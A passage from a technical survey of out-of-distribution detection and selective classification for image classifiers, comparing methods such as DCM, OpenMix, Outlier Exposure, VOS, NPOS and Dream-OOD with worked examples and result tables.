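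DCM's low calibration error is weaker evidence that it abstains well because, as with focal loss, calibration can improve without better ranking. Temperature scaling, the most common way to recalibrate a network, divides all logits by one number. With two classes, this cannot change how the answers rank by confidence, and with more classes it usually changes the ranking only slightly. In Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but hardly improved abstention. Ensembles, which reorder the answers, improved abstention the most.

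### Familiar data

Ordinary fine-tuning is often better when the test data match the training data. The table shows percentage coverage at 99% accuracy on familiar data.

| Dataset | Plain | Fine-tuning | DCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.0 ± 0.1 | 91.6 ± 0.9 | 83.9 ± 1.0 |
| Waterbirds | 90.1 ± 0.0 | 91.8 ± 0.0 | 91.9 ± 0.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 60.5 ± 25.5 | 97.3 ± 0.7 | 82.4 ± 5.3 |
| FMoW | 3.7 ± 1.8 | 5.9 ± 1.2 | 6.3 ± 2.0 |

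On CIFAR-10, DCM did worse than the network it started from. On images from the familiar Camelyon17 hospitals, its accuracy without abstaining was 95.3%, compared with 98.3% for fine-tuning, and its calibration error was 9.9%, compared with 2.8%. (The 95.3% comes from the appendix. The main table's 80.6% covers familiar and unseen hospitals together.) The 250 mistakes in the earlier example are labelled examples of what the network finds difficult, but DCM doesn't train the network on their correct labels, which makes sense only if the engineer expects the data to change.

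### Whether outliers help to find mistakes

Outlier Exposure uses photographs of unrelated things, which are easier to collect than mistakes. In the CIFAR-100 experiments described earlier, however, it made confidence slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports the same problem on CIFAR-10. Three networks were trained with and without 300,000 random images as outliers, and compared on FPR95, here the share of wrong answers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of right ones. Adding the outliers raised it from 43.3% to 46.9%, from 30.2% to 38.8% and from 38.6% to 45.9%. The AUROC barely changed on two of the networks, so much of the harm was at thresholds that accept nearly all right answers.

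They found that Outlier Exposure lowers confidence in correct answers and also draws the internal features of each class closer together relative to the distance between classes. Tighter clusters make outliers easier to detect, because outliers tend to fall outside them. But a misclassified image usually lies inside the cluster of the wrong class, and tightening that cluster removes information about which images were difficult.

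OpenMix changes both the target and the outliers. It adds a reject class and blends each outlier with a training image. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% bridge gets a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "reject". These blends fill the sparse regions between the familiar classes and the outliers, where ordinary training does little to control confidence. After training, the confidence score is the largest probability among the original classes.

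The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10, using the network on which Outlier Exposure did the most harm. The right-hand column shows the average over six collections of unfamiliar images.

| Training | Wrong answers accepted | OOD images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 38.8% | 3.5% |
| OpenMix | 22.1% | 16.9% |

OpenMix improved on ordinary training at both tasks and raised accuracy from 95.9% to 97.2%, but Outlier Exposure remained far better at detecting OOD images. On CIFAR-100, the share of wrong answers that were accepted fell by only about one or two percentage points with OpenMix.

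On another CIFAR-10 network, only the two changes together improved both mistake detection and accuracy. Blending the outliers but spreading their part of the target evenly over the known classes raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 43.3% to 61.8%. Adding a reject class without blending lowered that share to 40.0%, close to the full method's 39.6%, but slightly reduced accuracy, which the full method increased. On severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, OpenMix raised the AUROC for detecting mistakes from 73.3% to 80.4%.

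Zhu and colleagues remark that misclassified examples would be the best auxiliary data but are too scarce in the training set. DCM addresses this scarcity by holding out labelled data, while OpenMix needs no held-out data but depends on artificial blends. Neither group compared its method with the other's.

### Judging both kinds of failure together

A method that helps with one kind of failure but harms the other should be tested on both together. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* proposes the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) as the main measure. AURC is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, so a classifier scores better if it makes fewer mistakes or gives its mistakes lower confidence than its correct answers.

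One of its comparisons shows why AUROC alone can mislead. ConfidNet trains a second network to estimate the probability of the true class, while Monte Carlo dropout averages 50 predictions made with different units switched off at random. ConfidNet had the higher AUROC for detecting mistakes on CIFAR-100. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and the average error among accepted answers was 6.7% with dropout and 7.3% with ConfidNet.

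The study's benchmark covers corrupted images, new subtypes of known classes, new hospitals and entirely new classes. No published method it tested beat simple softmax baselines across this range, but it did not test Outlier Exposure or DCM. Its Camelyon17 results show the risk of choosing a method by its performance on familiar data. Deep Gamblers' abstention score cut the average error at familiar hospitals from 1.0% to 0.4%, but raised it at the unseen hospital from 14.3% to 21.8%. Results on this dataset varied so much that the benchmark averaged them over ten training runs, whereas Choi and colleagues used three.

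Rounding can make the baseline of plain confidence look worse than it is. At standard 32-bit precision, many very high confidences round to exactly 1, so their order is lost. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUROC for detecting mistakes from 94.9% to 85.9%. A new method can therefore appear to beat plain confidence only because its scores are less extreme.

Li, Sha and colleagues extended AURC to systems with separate thresholds for foreign inputs and doubtful answers. Combining the two scores cannot make their measure worse, because it uses the best pair of thresholds for the test data at each coverage. A real system has to choose its thresholds beforehand, so they also chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the foreign images and then tested on handwritten digits. They reported the F1 score, which balances the correctness of accepted answers against the share of familiar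 images answered correctly. The combined scores reached an F1 of 26.0%, compared with 31.9% when the thresholds were chosen on the test images. The 26.0% was still slightly better than the result for either score alone (24.4% and 24.9%).

They also developed SURE+, a training recipe that uses blended and distorted images and averages the network's weights over time. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. With plain confidence as the only score, it lowered the combined measure from 202 to 173 on near-OOD tests and from 368 to 314 on more distant ones. A value of 1,000 would mean that every accepted answer was wrong. SURE+ does not use a collection of outliers for training.

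Other recent work supports keeping the detection of errors separate from the detection of unfamiliar inputs. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) considers a third quantity alongside error and unfamiliarity, which is how reproducible a detector's verdict is. Scores that suited one of the three could do worse than chance on another. *ShiftGuard* (2026) found that on clean, familiar images, scores based on confidence matched or beat those that also used distances between internal features. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) cites a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift in which no score was best throughout.

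Some evidence suggests that one training method can help detect both mistakes and OOD inputs. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) trains a vision-language model to push artificial features away from the descriptions of the known classes. The method was mainly meant to detect mistakes, but it also improved OOD detection on ImageNet, lowering FPR95 by 4.48 points and raising AUROC by 0.64 points. Choi and colleagues have not tested whether a network trained on its own mistakes also becomes less confident about new classes, and they leave the combined problem to future work.

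## Generating pseudo-inputs at the edge of the data

An engineer who has no outliers and no unlabelled data from deployment can instead generate artificial examples, called pseudo-inputs, and minimise confidence on those. Ideally they would cover all the space that the training data leave empty, but there is far too much of it. Suppose the training data occupy the middle fifth of the range of each feature. With two features they fill 4% of the space, and with ten about one ten-millionth. The fraction would be far smaller for a CIFAR image, which consists of 3,072 numbers.

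Most generators therefore place pseudo-inputs at the edge of the data, where examples become scarce. The hope is that the classifier's low confidence there will extend to all inputs further out.

### The boundary claim

Lee and colleagues illustrated the idea with a classifier for points in a square running from −50 to 50 in both directions. Each of the two classes formed a bell-shaped cluster. They trained the same small ReLU network twice with the confidence loss, each time on a different set of 100 random outliers. When the outliers came from the whole square, the network stayed overconfident in areas around the clusters. With outliers from a smaller square, running from −20 to 20, it was confident only on the clusters and was unsure even in the outer 84% of the space, which contained no training points.

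The smaller square contained one outlier per 16 square units, compared with one per 100 in the larger. Lee and colleagues expect that enough outliers from the larger square would work equally well, but the number needed becomes unmanageable as the number of features grows. However, the smaller square is only loosely an "edge". It extends 40% of the way to the sides of the space, so the network had to extrapolate to only about two and a half times the distance covered in training.

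Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg (2022), in *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training*, report a similar effect for networks that predict a number together with its likely error. On artificial data, the predicted error levelled off at an arbitrary value away from the training points. Adding pseudo-inputs near those points brought it to the intended value, even farther from the data.

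### Adding noise to training data

The simplest generator adds random noise to each training example:

$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

According to Segonne and colleagues, Hafner and colleagues used this technique in a 2018 method called noise contrastive priors. Segonne and colleagues had planned to use it too, but found that the noisy points were not reliably out-of-distribution and that training on them made the model too uncertain.

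Choosing $\sigma$ is difficult. For a single feature that follows a standard normal distribution, setting $\sigma$ to 0.5 puts 93% of the pseudo-inputs within two standard deviations of the mean, where 95% of the data also lie, so the network learns to be unsure about familiar inputs. Large noise puts pseudo-inputs well beyond the edge of the data, and the distance grows with the number of features. With 11 such features and $\sigma = 15$, noise typically moves a point by about 50 units, while the data lie about 3 units from their centre.

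Images present another problem, because a noisy photograph of a cat still shows a cat. A network trained to be unsure about it may learn to treat noise as a sign of an outlier, and then abstain on noisy photographs that it could have classified correctly.

### A generative adversarial network

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator estimates the probability $D(x)$ that an image is real. Ordinarily, the generator learns to imitate the training data. Lee and colleagues redirected it towards the edge by adding the classifier's confidence loss to the objective:

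$$\min_G \max_D \;\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[KL(U \,\|\, f(x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_{\text{train}}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\big[\log(1 - D(x))\big]$$

The KL term pushes the generator towards images the classifier is unsure about. The term with $\log D(x)$ involves only real images and trains the discriminator to recognise them. The last term trains the discriminator to reject generated images and the generator to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real, which keeps the generated images close to real ones.

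Suppose $\beta = 1$ and a classifier of ten digits is already unsure about random noise. The generator might then face these costs:

| Generated image | $D(x)$ | $\log(1 - D(x))$ | KL term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear digit | 0.50 | −0.69 | 1.85 | 1.16 |
| Malformed digit | 0.40 | −0.51 | 0.10 | −0.41 |
| Random noise | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The malformed digit has the lowest total, so training pushes the generator towards images like it. With $\beta = 0.1$, however, the total would be −0.51 for the clear digit and −0.50 for the malformed one. Training would then push the generator slightly towards ordinary digits, and the classifier would learn to be unsure about them.

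Lee and colleagues train the discriminator, generator and classifier together, updating them in that order each round. The classifier uses cross-entropy on labelled images and the confidence loss on generated ones. Their argument that this procedure must converge fails because it assumes the objective falls steadily, whereas the discriminator's update raises it. GANs are also known to be unstable to train.

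The next table gives the share of OOD images detected at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. The right-hand column gives results with a term that Lee and colleagues added to penalise similarity between generated images.

| Training data | OOD images | Ordinary training | With GAN | With GAN and diversity term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 47.4% | 90.1% | 92.3% |
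| House numbers | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| House numbers | LSUN | 46.3% | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 13.7% | 25.4% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 35.0% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 39.1% | 49.1% |

The GAN worked very well when the classifier was trained on house numbers. When it was trained on CIFAR-10, the GAN's images were more useful than real house numbers as outliers for detecting TinyImageNet and LSUN images, but the network still accepted most of the unfamiliar images. Accuracy on familiar images did not fall, and calibration error on CIFAR-10 fell from 18.5% to 14.6%. An ordinary GAN, which imitates the training data, often helped too. Lee and colleagues suggest that it may produce a few images at the edge of the data by accident.

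Lee and colleagues tuned $\beta$ on images from each outlier collection, so the results do not show how well the method works when no outliers are available. They also reported the best test result for each method.

They also present a two-dimensional example in which the generated points surround both clusters of data. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that the classifier in this example had already been trained on outliers near the data, so it gave the generator information that someone without such outliers would not have. When they trained everything from scratch, the generated points were close to the data but covered only part of its edge, even after much tuning.

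The KL term may explain the gaps. Before a classifier of two clusters has trained on any outliers, it is unsure mainly in the strip between the clusters, and it may be highly confident on their far sides. The KL term pushes the generator towards this strip, so the classifier gets no examples that would make it unsure elsewhere. The diversity term counteracts this, which may be why it usually helped.

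### Moving downhill in likelihood

Segonne and colleagues avoid the GAN by working directly with an estimate of the data's density, which is high where examples are common and low where they are rare. Their generator works in four steps:

1. Fit a density model to the training inputs. For tables of numbers, they use a mixture of Gaussians, a sum of bell-shaped bumps.
2. Draw starting points from the data, one per training example.
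3. Move each point by gradient descent so that its likelihood under the density model falls.
4. Stop at a likelihood threshold or after a fixed number of steps.

The experiments used a step size of 0.4, a threshold of 0.005 and at most five steps. The procedure runs before the network's uncertainty is trained, and it can move all the points in parallel. In the experiments with image models, pseudo-inputs increased computation by about 26%.

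Segonne and colleagues describe the movement as minimising the likelihood, which could mean descending either the density or its logarithm. The choice makes a large difference. For a standard normal distribution, the slope of the log-density at $x$ is $-x$, so each step of 0.4 gives

$$x \leftarrow x + 0.4x = 1.4x$$

The slope of the density itself is $-x$ times the density, which becomes tiny in the tails. A point that starts at 1.5 would move as follows:

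| Steps taken | Descending log-density | Descending density |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 2.94 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 4.12 | 1.72 |

If the threshold of 0.005 applies to the density, the point is still just above the threshold at 2.94, where the density is 0.0053, so it takes another step and ends at 4.12, well beyond the edge. Descending the density would leave the point at 1.84 after five steps, still among the data.

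Many points would not reach the edge even with the log-density. A point at 0.1 reaches only 0.54 in five steps, and a point at 0 does not move. In this example, about 42% of the pseudo-inputs would still be above the threshold when the descent ended, so the model would be trained to be uncertain on many familiar inputs.

### Ablations of the density-based generator

Segonne and colleagues tested whether location matters by comparing pseudo-inputs near the data with distant ones made by adding noise with a standard deviation of 15. The task was regression, and the model learned to widen its error bars towards a chosen prior. The table shows the average KL divergence between the model's uncertainty and that prior away from the data, where lower is better.

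| Pseudo-inputs | Power plant output (4 features) | White wine quality (11 features) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.655 | 1.719 |
| Far from the data | 0.023 | 0.941 |
| Near the edge | 0.019 | 0.072 |

Pseudo-inputs near the edge were far more effective than distant ones on the wine data, but only slightly more effective on the power plant data. Noise of this size moves a typical point about 30 units with four features and 50 with eleven, which may contribute to the difference, but two datasets are too few to establish that. The result also depends on where the test points lie, since having most of them near the edge would favour a model trained there.

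The improvement over using no pseudo-inputs was more consistent. Edge pseudo-inputs lowered the divergence in 23 of 24 cases, which were 12 datasets and 12 altered versions whose test data came from a gap in the training data.

A second comparison used the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a score that rewards a good fit to the data and penalises departures from the prior. Higher scores are better. The table shows six of the 12 datasets.

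| Dataset | No pseudo-inputs | Gaussian noise | Density-based, no descent | Density-based, with descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.17 | −0.47 | 1.23 | 1.19 |
| Building energy | 0.65 | −0.52 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Naval propulsion | 0.12 | −0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Red wine | −2.36 | −1.75 | −2.19 | −2.00 |
| White wine | −2.01 | −1.55 | −2.03 | −1.82 |
| Yacht | 1.04 | −0.51 | −21.80 | −17.60 |

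The full generator beat Gaussian noise on eight of the 12 datasets. Noise was a weak baseline, since it scored lower than training without pseudo-inputs on nine. The full generator scored higher than training without pseudo-inputs on 11, but on seven of those the gain was 0.03 or less.

Noise was better on both wine datasets, a protein structure dataset and, by a wide margin, Yacht. The Yacht dataset has only 308 examples, and adding density-based pseudo-inputs lowered the ELBO from 1.04 to −17.60. The test log-likelihood fell only from 1.33 to 0.90, so the predictions deteriorated much less than the ELBO did.

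These scores provide little evidence that descent causes the generator's advantage over noise. When Segonne and colleagues left the pseudo-inputs at their starting points, the generator beat noise on the same eight datasets. Descent raised the score on eight of the 12 datasets and lowered it on four. The ELBO is also a poor test of the boundary claim because it measures performance on test examples, whereas the KL divergence measures uncertainty away from the data.

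On the carbon nanotube data, going from no steps to ten raised the log-likelihood from 1.360 to 1.437 but lowered the ELBO from 1.253 to 1.183, and Segonne and colleagues settled on five as a compromise. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 made almost no difference, but at 0.001 both scores were nearly identical to those with no steps. This is puzzling, because a lower threshold should let points travel further if they stop once their density falls below it.

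The number of pseudo-inputs had little influence, since the loss averages over them.

### When the edge does not control the rest

The boundary claim conflicts with the tendency of ReLU networks to become confident far from their training data. A network avoids this only if its largest logits grow at the same rate. The confidence loss only makes the logits similar at the pseudo-inputs, and Vernekar and colleagues point out that it does not explicitly enforce equal growth.

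In a two-class example, the gap between the logits changes linearly across an outer region. Training leaves a gap of 0 at a pseudo-input at $x = 3$ and 0.1 at another at $x = 4$. The second has a confidence of 0.525 and a loss of about 0.001, so there is almost nothing left for training to correct. But the gap grows by 0.1 per unit and reaches 5 at $x = 53$, where confidence is 0.993.

Vernekar and colleagues saw this in two dimensions. They used the same kind of network as Lee and colleagues, a square of the same size, and clusters centred 10 units to either side of the middle. After training with outliers close to the clusters, the network was highly confident at many points further out. Changing the number of network units or input dimensions gave similar results. Sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, reduced the problem but did not remove it. When the training outliers came from the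 whole square, the network separated familiar from unfamiliar points well.

The apparent contradiction with Lee and colleagues' experiment may come from the range of distances the outliers covered. Their smaller square had outliers at many distances from the clusters, which restricts the slope of the logits as well as their values. If the second pseudo-input in the example were at $x = 20$ instead of 4, the same gap of 0.1 would give a confidence of only 0.57 at $x = 53$. An engineer should therefore spread pseudo-inputs over a range of distances rather than pack them into a thin shell.

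Images cannot be infinitely far from the training data, but Vernekar and colleagues argue that a classifier is still likely to be highly confident on unfamiliar ones, because high confidence only requires one logit to be well above the others. Their experiments support this for points at moderate distances but did not include images.

Vernekar and colleagues recommend labelling the pseudo-inputs as a reject class. In their experiment, a network trained this way with outliers near the clusters also rejected the distant test points. A uniform prediction far from the data requires the fastest-growing logits to grow at exactly the same rate, whereas a reject logit only has to grow faster than the others. If the reject logit goes from 5 below the best class at $x = 2$ to 5 above it at $x = 4$, it gains 5 per unit on that class, and the rejection gets stronger further out if the trend continues.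 They acknowledge that they cannot guarantee this outcome.

The reject class also needs pseudo-inputs on every side of the data. Lee and colleagues had trained a network with a reject class on CIFAR-10, using house numbers as the only outliers. At the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the network detected 99.6% of house numbers but none of the TinyImageNet or LSUN images. Training with the confidence loss instead detected about 10% of those images. Vernekar and colleagues suggest that such poor results arise when the outliers do not follow the boundary of the data.

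### Generating outliers the classifier is confident about

A GAN can also generate pseudo-inputs where the classifier is currently overconfident, as in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples* (Sricharan and Srivastava, 2018). The paper's objective has nearly the same terms as Lee and colleagues' objective, but the generator maximises it. The generator is therefore trained to produce images that the discriminator classifies as fake and the classifier labels with confidence. The classifier is then trained to be unsure about those images, and the process repeats.

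For the generator, they reverse the KL divergence to $KL(f(x) \,\|\, U)$, because the original form can be high even when the classifier isn't confident. Suppose a classifier gives nine of ten classes a probability of one ninth each and the tenth a probability of one in a billion. Its confidence is only 0.11, but its divergence in the original form is 1.75, almost as high as the 1.85 for the clear digit in the earlier table. A generator trained on the original form could therefore score well without finding any confident mistakes. In the reversed form, the divergence is 0.11 for this prediction and 1.80 for the clear digit. The classifier still trains with the original form, which pushes it more strongly towards uniform predictions.

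When trained on handwritten characters, the generator produced well-defined fragments of characters, while Lee and colleagues' generator produced images that looked like complete ones. When the unfamiliar images were pictures of clothing, the classifier performed almost as well as one that had trained on the clothing pictures. On CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC was about 12% higher on average than that of Lee and colleagues' GAN across three sets of unfamiliar images.

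Vernekar and colleagues include this method in their criticism, but it partly addresses the problem they describe, because the generator can search for overconfidence far from the data. However, the objective does not ensure that the search is complete. It rewards both the discriminator and the generator when a fake is obvious, so it does not push the generator to stay near the data, and the generator may keep producing a few kinds of image. In an unbounded space, a ReLU network would also usually have confident regions beyond any finite set of pseudo-inputs.

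### Density estimates and high-dimensional data

Segonne and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it needs a density estimate. They found that coarse estimates were often good enough, but they warn against using the generator as a black box, because a poor estimate can put pseudo-inputs in the wrong places.

In the earlier example, a point at 1.5 moved outwards to 2.10 and 2.94. Suppose the density model instead has two equal bumps, centred at 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. Descending the log-density then moves the same point to 1.91 and 2.02, and it settles at 2, in the valley between the bumps. The network should be unsure about inputs there if they really are rare. But if the training set just happened to contain few of them, training on the pseudo-input makes the network unsure about ordinary inputs.

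Such errors become harder to avoid as the number of features grows. The mixtures that Segonne and colleagues fitted treat the features as independent within each bump. For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, the point (1.5, 1.5) is almost two billion times as likely as (1.5, −1.5), but a single such bump gives both points the same density. A mixture can trace the correlation with a row of small bumps, but when dozens of features vary together, it needs many more bumps and more data to place them.

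Density thresholds do not transfer well either. The highest density of a standard normal distribution is 0.40 with one feature, 0.010 with five and 0.004 with six. A threshold of 0.005 would therefore stop every point before its first step with six or more features. Real data are usually more concentrated, which raises the density by an amount that differs between datasets. Segonne and colleagues used the same threshold for datasets with between 4 and 81 features.

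Even with a perfect density estimate, the edge of the data would be too large to cover when there are many features. Placing one pseudo-input at each corner of a box around the data takes four points with two features, 2,048 with 11 and about $2 \times 10^{24}$ with 81. The GAN has the same problem. It covers the edge incompletely even in two dimensions, and Vernekar and colleagues expect its coverage to get worse in higher dimensions.

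Segonne and colleagues also note that, for images, some density models assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Moving towards lower likelihood in such a model may therefore not lead away from the data. In their image experiments, they placed pseudo-inputs among the compact codes that a generative model uses to represent images, where they always found the density estimate adequate. A classifier's internal features are a similar alternative to raw pixels.

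## Synthesising outliers in feature space and with image generators

The last hidden layer of a classifier turns each input into a list of numbers, its features, from which the final layer computes the logits. An input usually has a few hundred features, far fewer than an image has pixels. Training also groups inputs of the same class together in feature space, which makes the empty space around the classes easier to find. An outlier in feature space is a list of numbers, so synthesising one doesn't require training a GAN to produce a convincing image.

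Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced virtual outlier synthesis (*VOS*), which samples outliers in feature space. They tested it on an object detector, a network that finds and labels each object in a photograph. The detector learned 20 everyday classes and then had to reject objects of other classes in COCO, a separate collection of everyday photographs.

| Outliers used in training | AUROC |
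|---|---|
| None (energy score) | 83.7% |
| GAN images | 83.7% |
| Blends of familiar objects | 64.0% |
| Familiar features with added noise | 68.0% |
| Pure noise in place of features | 86.0% |
| VOS | 88.7% |
| Real photographs (Outlier Exposure) | 90.2% |

Training on the GAN's images worked no better than training without outliers. Generating outliers in feature space was not enough by itself to improve on this. Adding noise to familiar features did much worse than the GAN, probably because many of the noisy features still resembled familiar ones. Pure noise came within three points of VOS, which was itself within two points of real photographs.

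### VOS

VOS assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. It repeats four steps throughout training:

1. It averages the features of each class to find the class's centre, and estimates one covariance matrix, which describes how the features spread around their centres. It uses 1,000 recent examples per class.
2. It draws 10,000 random points from each class's Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as a virtual outlier.
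3. It passes the virtual outliers through the final layer to get their logits and computes their energy.
4. It updates the network with the usual loss on real examples and an uncertainty loss that separates real examples from virtual outliers.

The uncertainty loss uses a small additional network $\phi$, which converts the energy $E$ into a score between 0 and 1:

$$g = \frac{1}{1+e^{\phi(E)}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{unc}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[-\log g] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{virtual}}[-\log(1-g)]$$

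The loss is low when $g$ is near 1 for real examples and near 0 for virtual ones. After deployment, the system flags inputs with a low $g$. The loss has neither the uniform target of the confidence loss nor the margins that energy fine-tuning requires.

Suppose there are two features and two classes, centred at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), each with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The least likely of 10,000 points drawn from the left-hand class typically lies about 4.3 units from the class's centre. Suppose this point is at (−0.4, 3.4), where the density is about one ten-thousandth of its value at the centre. The point is even farther from the right-hand class's centre, so a classifier that used the true distributions would still assign it to the left-hand class with 92% confidence.

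If the final layer gives logits of $-3x$ and $3x$, where $x$ is the first feature, the energy is −9.0 at the left-hand centre and −1.3 at the outlier. With $\phi(E) = E$, the outlier's score is 0.78 and its loss is 1.5, so training pushes its energy up. An outlier at (−3, 4.3), directly above the left-hand centre, would be harder to reject because it has the same logits as the centre. No function of energy can separate the two until training changes the features or the final layer.

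VOS checks only how unlikely a point is under its own class, so if the class centres were four units apart, an outlier from one class could land almost on the centre of the other. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) makes a related criticism, that virtual outliers may overlap with normal data when the features do not separate the two well.

With many features, such a collision is less likely, but the outliers are less extreme. For 512 independent features with a standard deviation of 1, a typical example is 22.6 units from the centre, and the least likely of 10,000 is only about 25.3 units from it. If the Gaussian underestimates the real spread by more than about 12%, the virtual outliers will be no farther out than ordinary examples.

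VOS lowered the object detector's FPR95 to 47.5%, from 56.9% with the energy score. In this section, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted, except in DCM's results. Labelling the virtual outliers as a reject class instead gave an FPR95 of 65.3% and made the detector worse at its ordinary task. On CIFAR-10, VOS lowered FPR95 from 33.0% to 24.9% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

### NPOS

*Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (Tao, Du and colleagues, 2023) drops the Gaussian assumption. Its method, NPOS, measures the distance from each training example's features to their $k$-th nearest neighbour, and treats a large distance as a sign that the example is at the edge of the data. It then makes copies of each edge example's features with random noise added, and keeps the copy that is farthest from its own $k$-th nearest neighbour.

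For example, if a single feature has training values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, and $k = 2$, the distances to the second-nearest neighbour are 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. NPOS adds noise to the value 1 because its distance is the largest. If this gives 0.7 and 1.4, their distances are 0.5 and 1.2, so NPOS keeps 1.4.

*OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS in a classifier that learns new classes over time, points out that some of the outliers NPOS selects can still lie among the training examples.

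NPOS also changes the classification loss so that the features of each class form a tighter cluster. Tao and colleagues tested the two changes separately on 100 ImageNet classes, starting from CLIP. The table gives the average FPR95 over four collections of unfamiliar images.

| Outliers | Ordinary cross-entropy | Loss for tighter clusters |
|---|---|---|
| VOS | 19.2% | 15.1% |
| NPOS | 17.9% | 5.8% |

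Replacing the Gaussians made little difference with ordinary cross-entropy but a large difference when the clusters were tight. This advantage was much smaller with all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where FPR95 was 37.9% for NPOS and 41.3% for VOS with the same classification loss. Both had an AUROC of 91.2%, compared with 90.6% for CLIP without fine-tuning.

### Dream-OOD

An engineer cannot look at a virtual outlier to check whether it is unfamiliar. *Dream the Impossible* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore turns outlier features into pictures with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from text. It starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a numerical representation of the text called an embedding.

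Dream-OOD first trains an image network so that its features for each picture resemble the image generator's embedding of the class name. A picture of a hen and the word "hen" then have similar representations. Dream-OOD finds outliers among these features with NPOS's nearest-neighbour procedure, then generates images from prompts in which an outlier replaces the embedding of "hen". These images may look somewhat like a hen or like no nameable object. Dream-OOD then trains the classifier on them with an uncertainty loss like the one in VOS.

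Du, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 images per class, or 100,000 in total. The table gives their average FPR95 for networks that did not start from CLIP.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary confidence | 80.2% | 48.1% |
| Best method without outliers | 65.7% | 41.2% |
| GAN images | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| VOS | 74.0% | 49.0% |
| NPOS | 46.7% | 44.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3% | 38.8% |

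On the ImageNet classes, Dream-OOD was only 2.4 points better than the best method without outliers, and NPOS and VOS were worse than that method. NPOS's 44.0% is far above the 5.8% that Tao and colleagues got with CLIP. The starting network can therefore matter much more than the synthesis method.

Simpler ways of prompting the generator worked less well. On CIFAR-100, prompts that named other classes gave an FPR95 of 49.9%. Averaging the embeddings of two known classes gave 43.4%, and many of the resulting images still showed a known class.

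Dream-OOD needs no collection of outliers, but it still draws on data beyond the classifier's training set through Stable Diffusion, which was trained on five billion captioned images. Those images probably included many scenes and textures like those in the tests.

### Synthetic outliers and real ones

Choi and colleagues compared DCM with these methods, copying the methods' results from the NPOS and Dream-OOD papers. Unlike DCM, those methods did not use samples from the test collections in training. The table shows some of the results for NPOS and for DCM with the energy score.

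| Training data | OOD images | FPR95, NPOS | FPR95, DCM | AUROC, NPOS | AUROC, DCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | 16.6% | 0.5% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 46.1% | 4.3% | 88.8% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 11.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 35.2% | 48.6% | 92.4% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 8.4% | 16.1% | 94.7% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 18.6% | 35.6% | 91.4% | 92.5% |

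The copied numbers mix the two conventions for FPR95, so only the AUROCs are directly comparable. They support DCM's large lead on ImageNet and NPOS's lead on textures with CIFAR-100. In the two CIFAR-10 rows, NPOS has the better FPR95 but DCM has the better AUROC, so neither method is clearly better.

The ImageNet comparison also involves different starting networks, since NPOS fine-tuned CLIP while DCM fine-tuned a network of the same design pretrained on ImageNet. DCM's lead therefore cannot be attributed entirely to its real outliers, although having samples of the test collection is an obvious advantage. The object detector comparison is fairer because Outlier Exposure used photographs from a collection other than the test set. It still beat VOS by 1.5 points.

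### Crossing a decision boundary

*BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps Dream-OOD's image network and generator but chooses the outlier features differently. It moves the features of each training example in small steps that increase the classification loss, and counts the steps until the predicted class changes. It selects the examples that needed the fewest steps and moves their features across the decision boundary and a fixed number of steps further. Stable Diffusion then turns the resulting features into images.

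In the example with two clusters, a left-hand point at (−0.5, 0) moving in steps of 0.2 units crosses the boundary on its third step. Two more steps take it to (0.5, 0), in the sparse region between the classes, but many more would put it among ordinary examples of the right-hand class. Like Lee and colleagues' GAN, BOOD may not cover the far sides of the classes.

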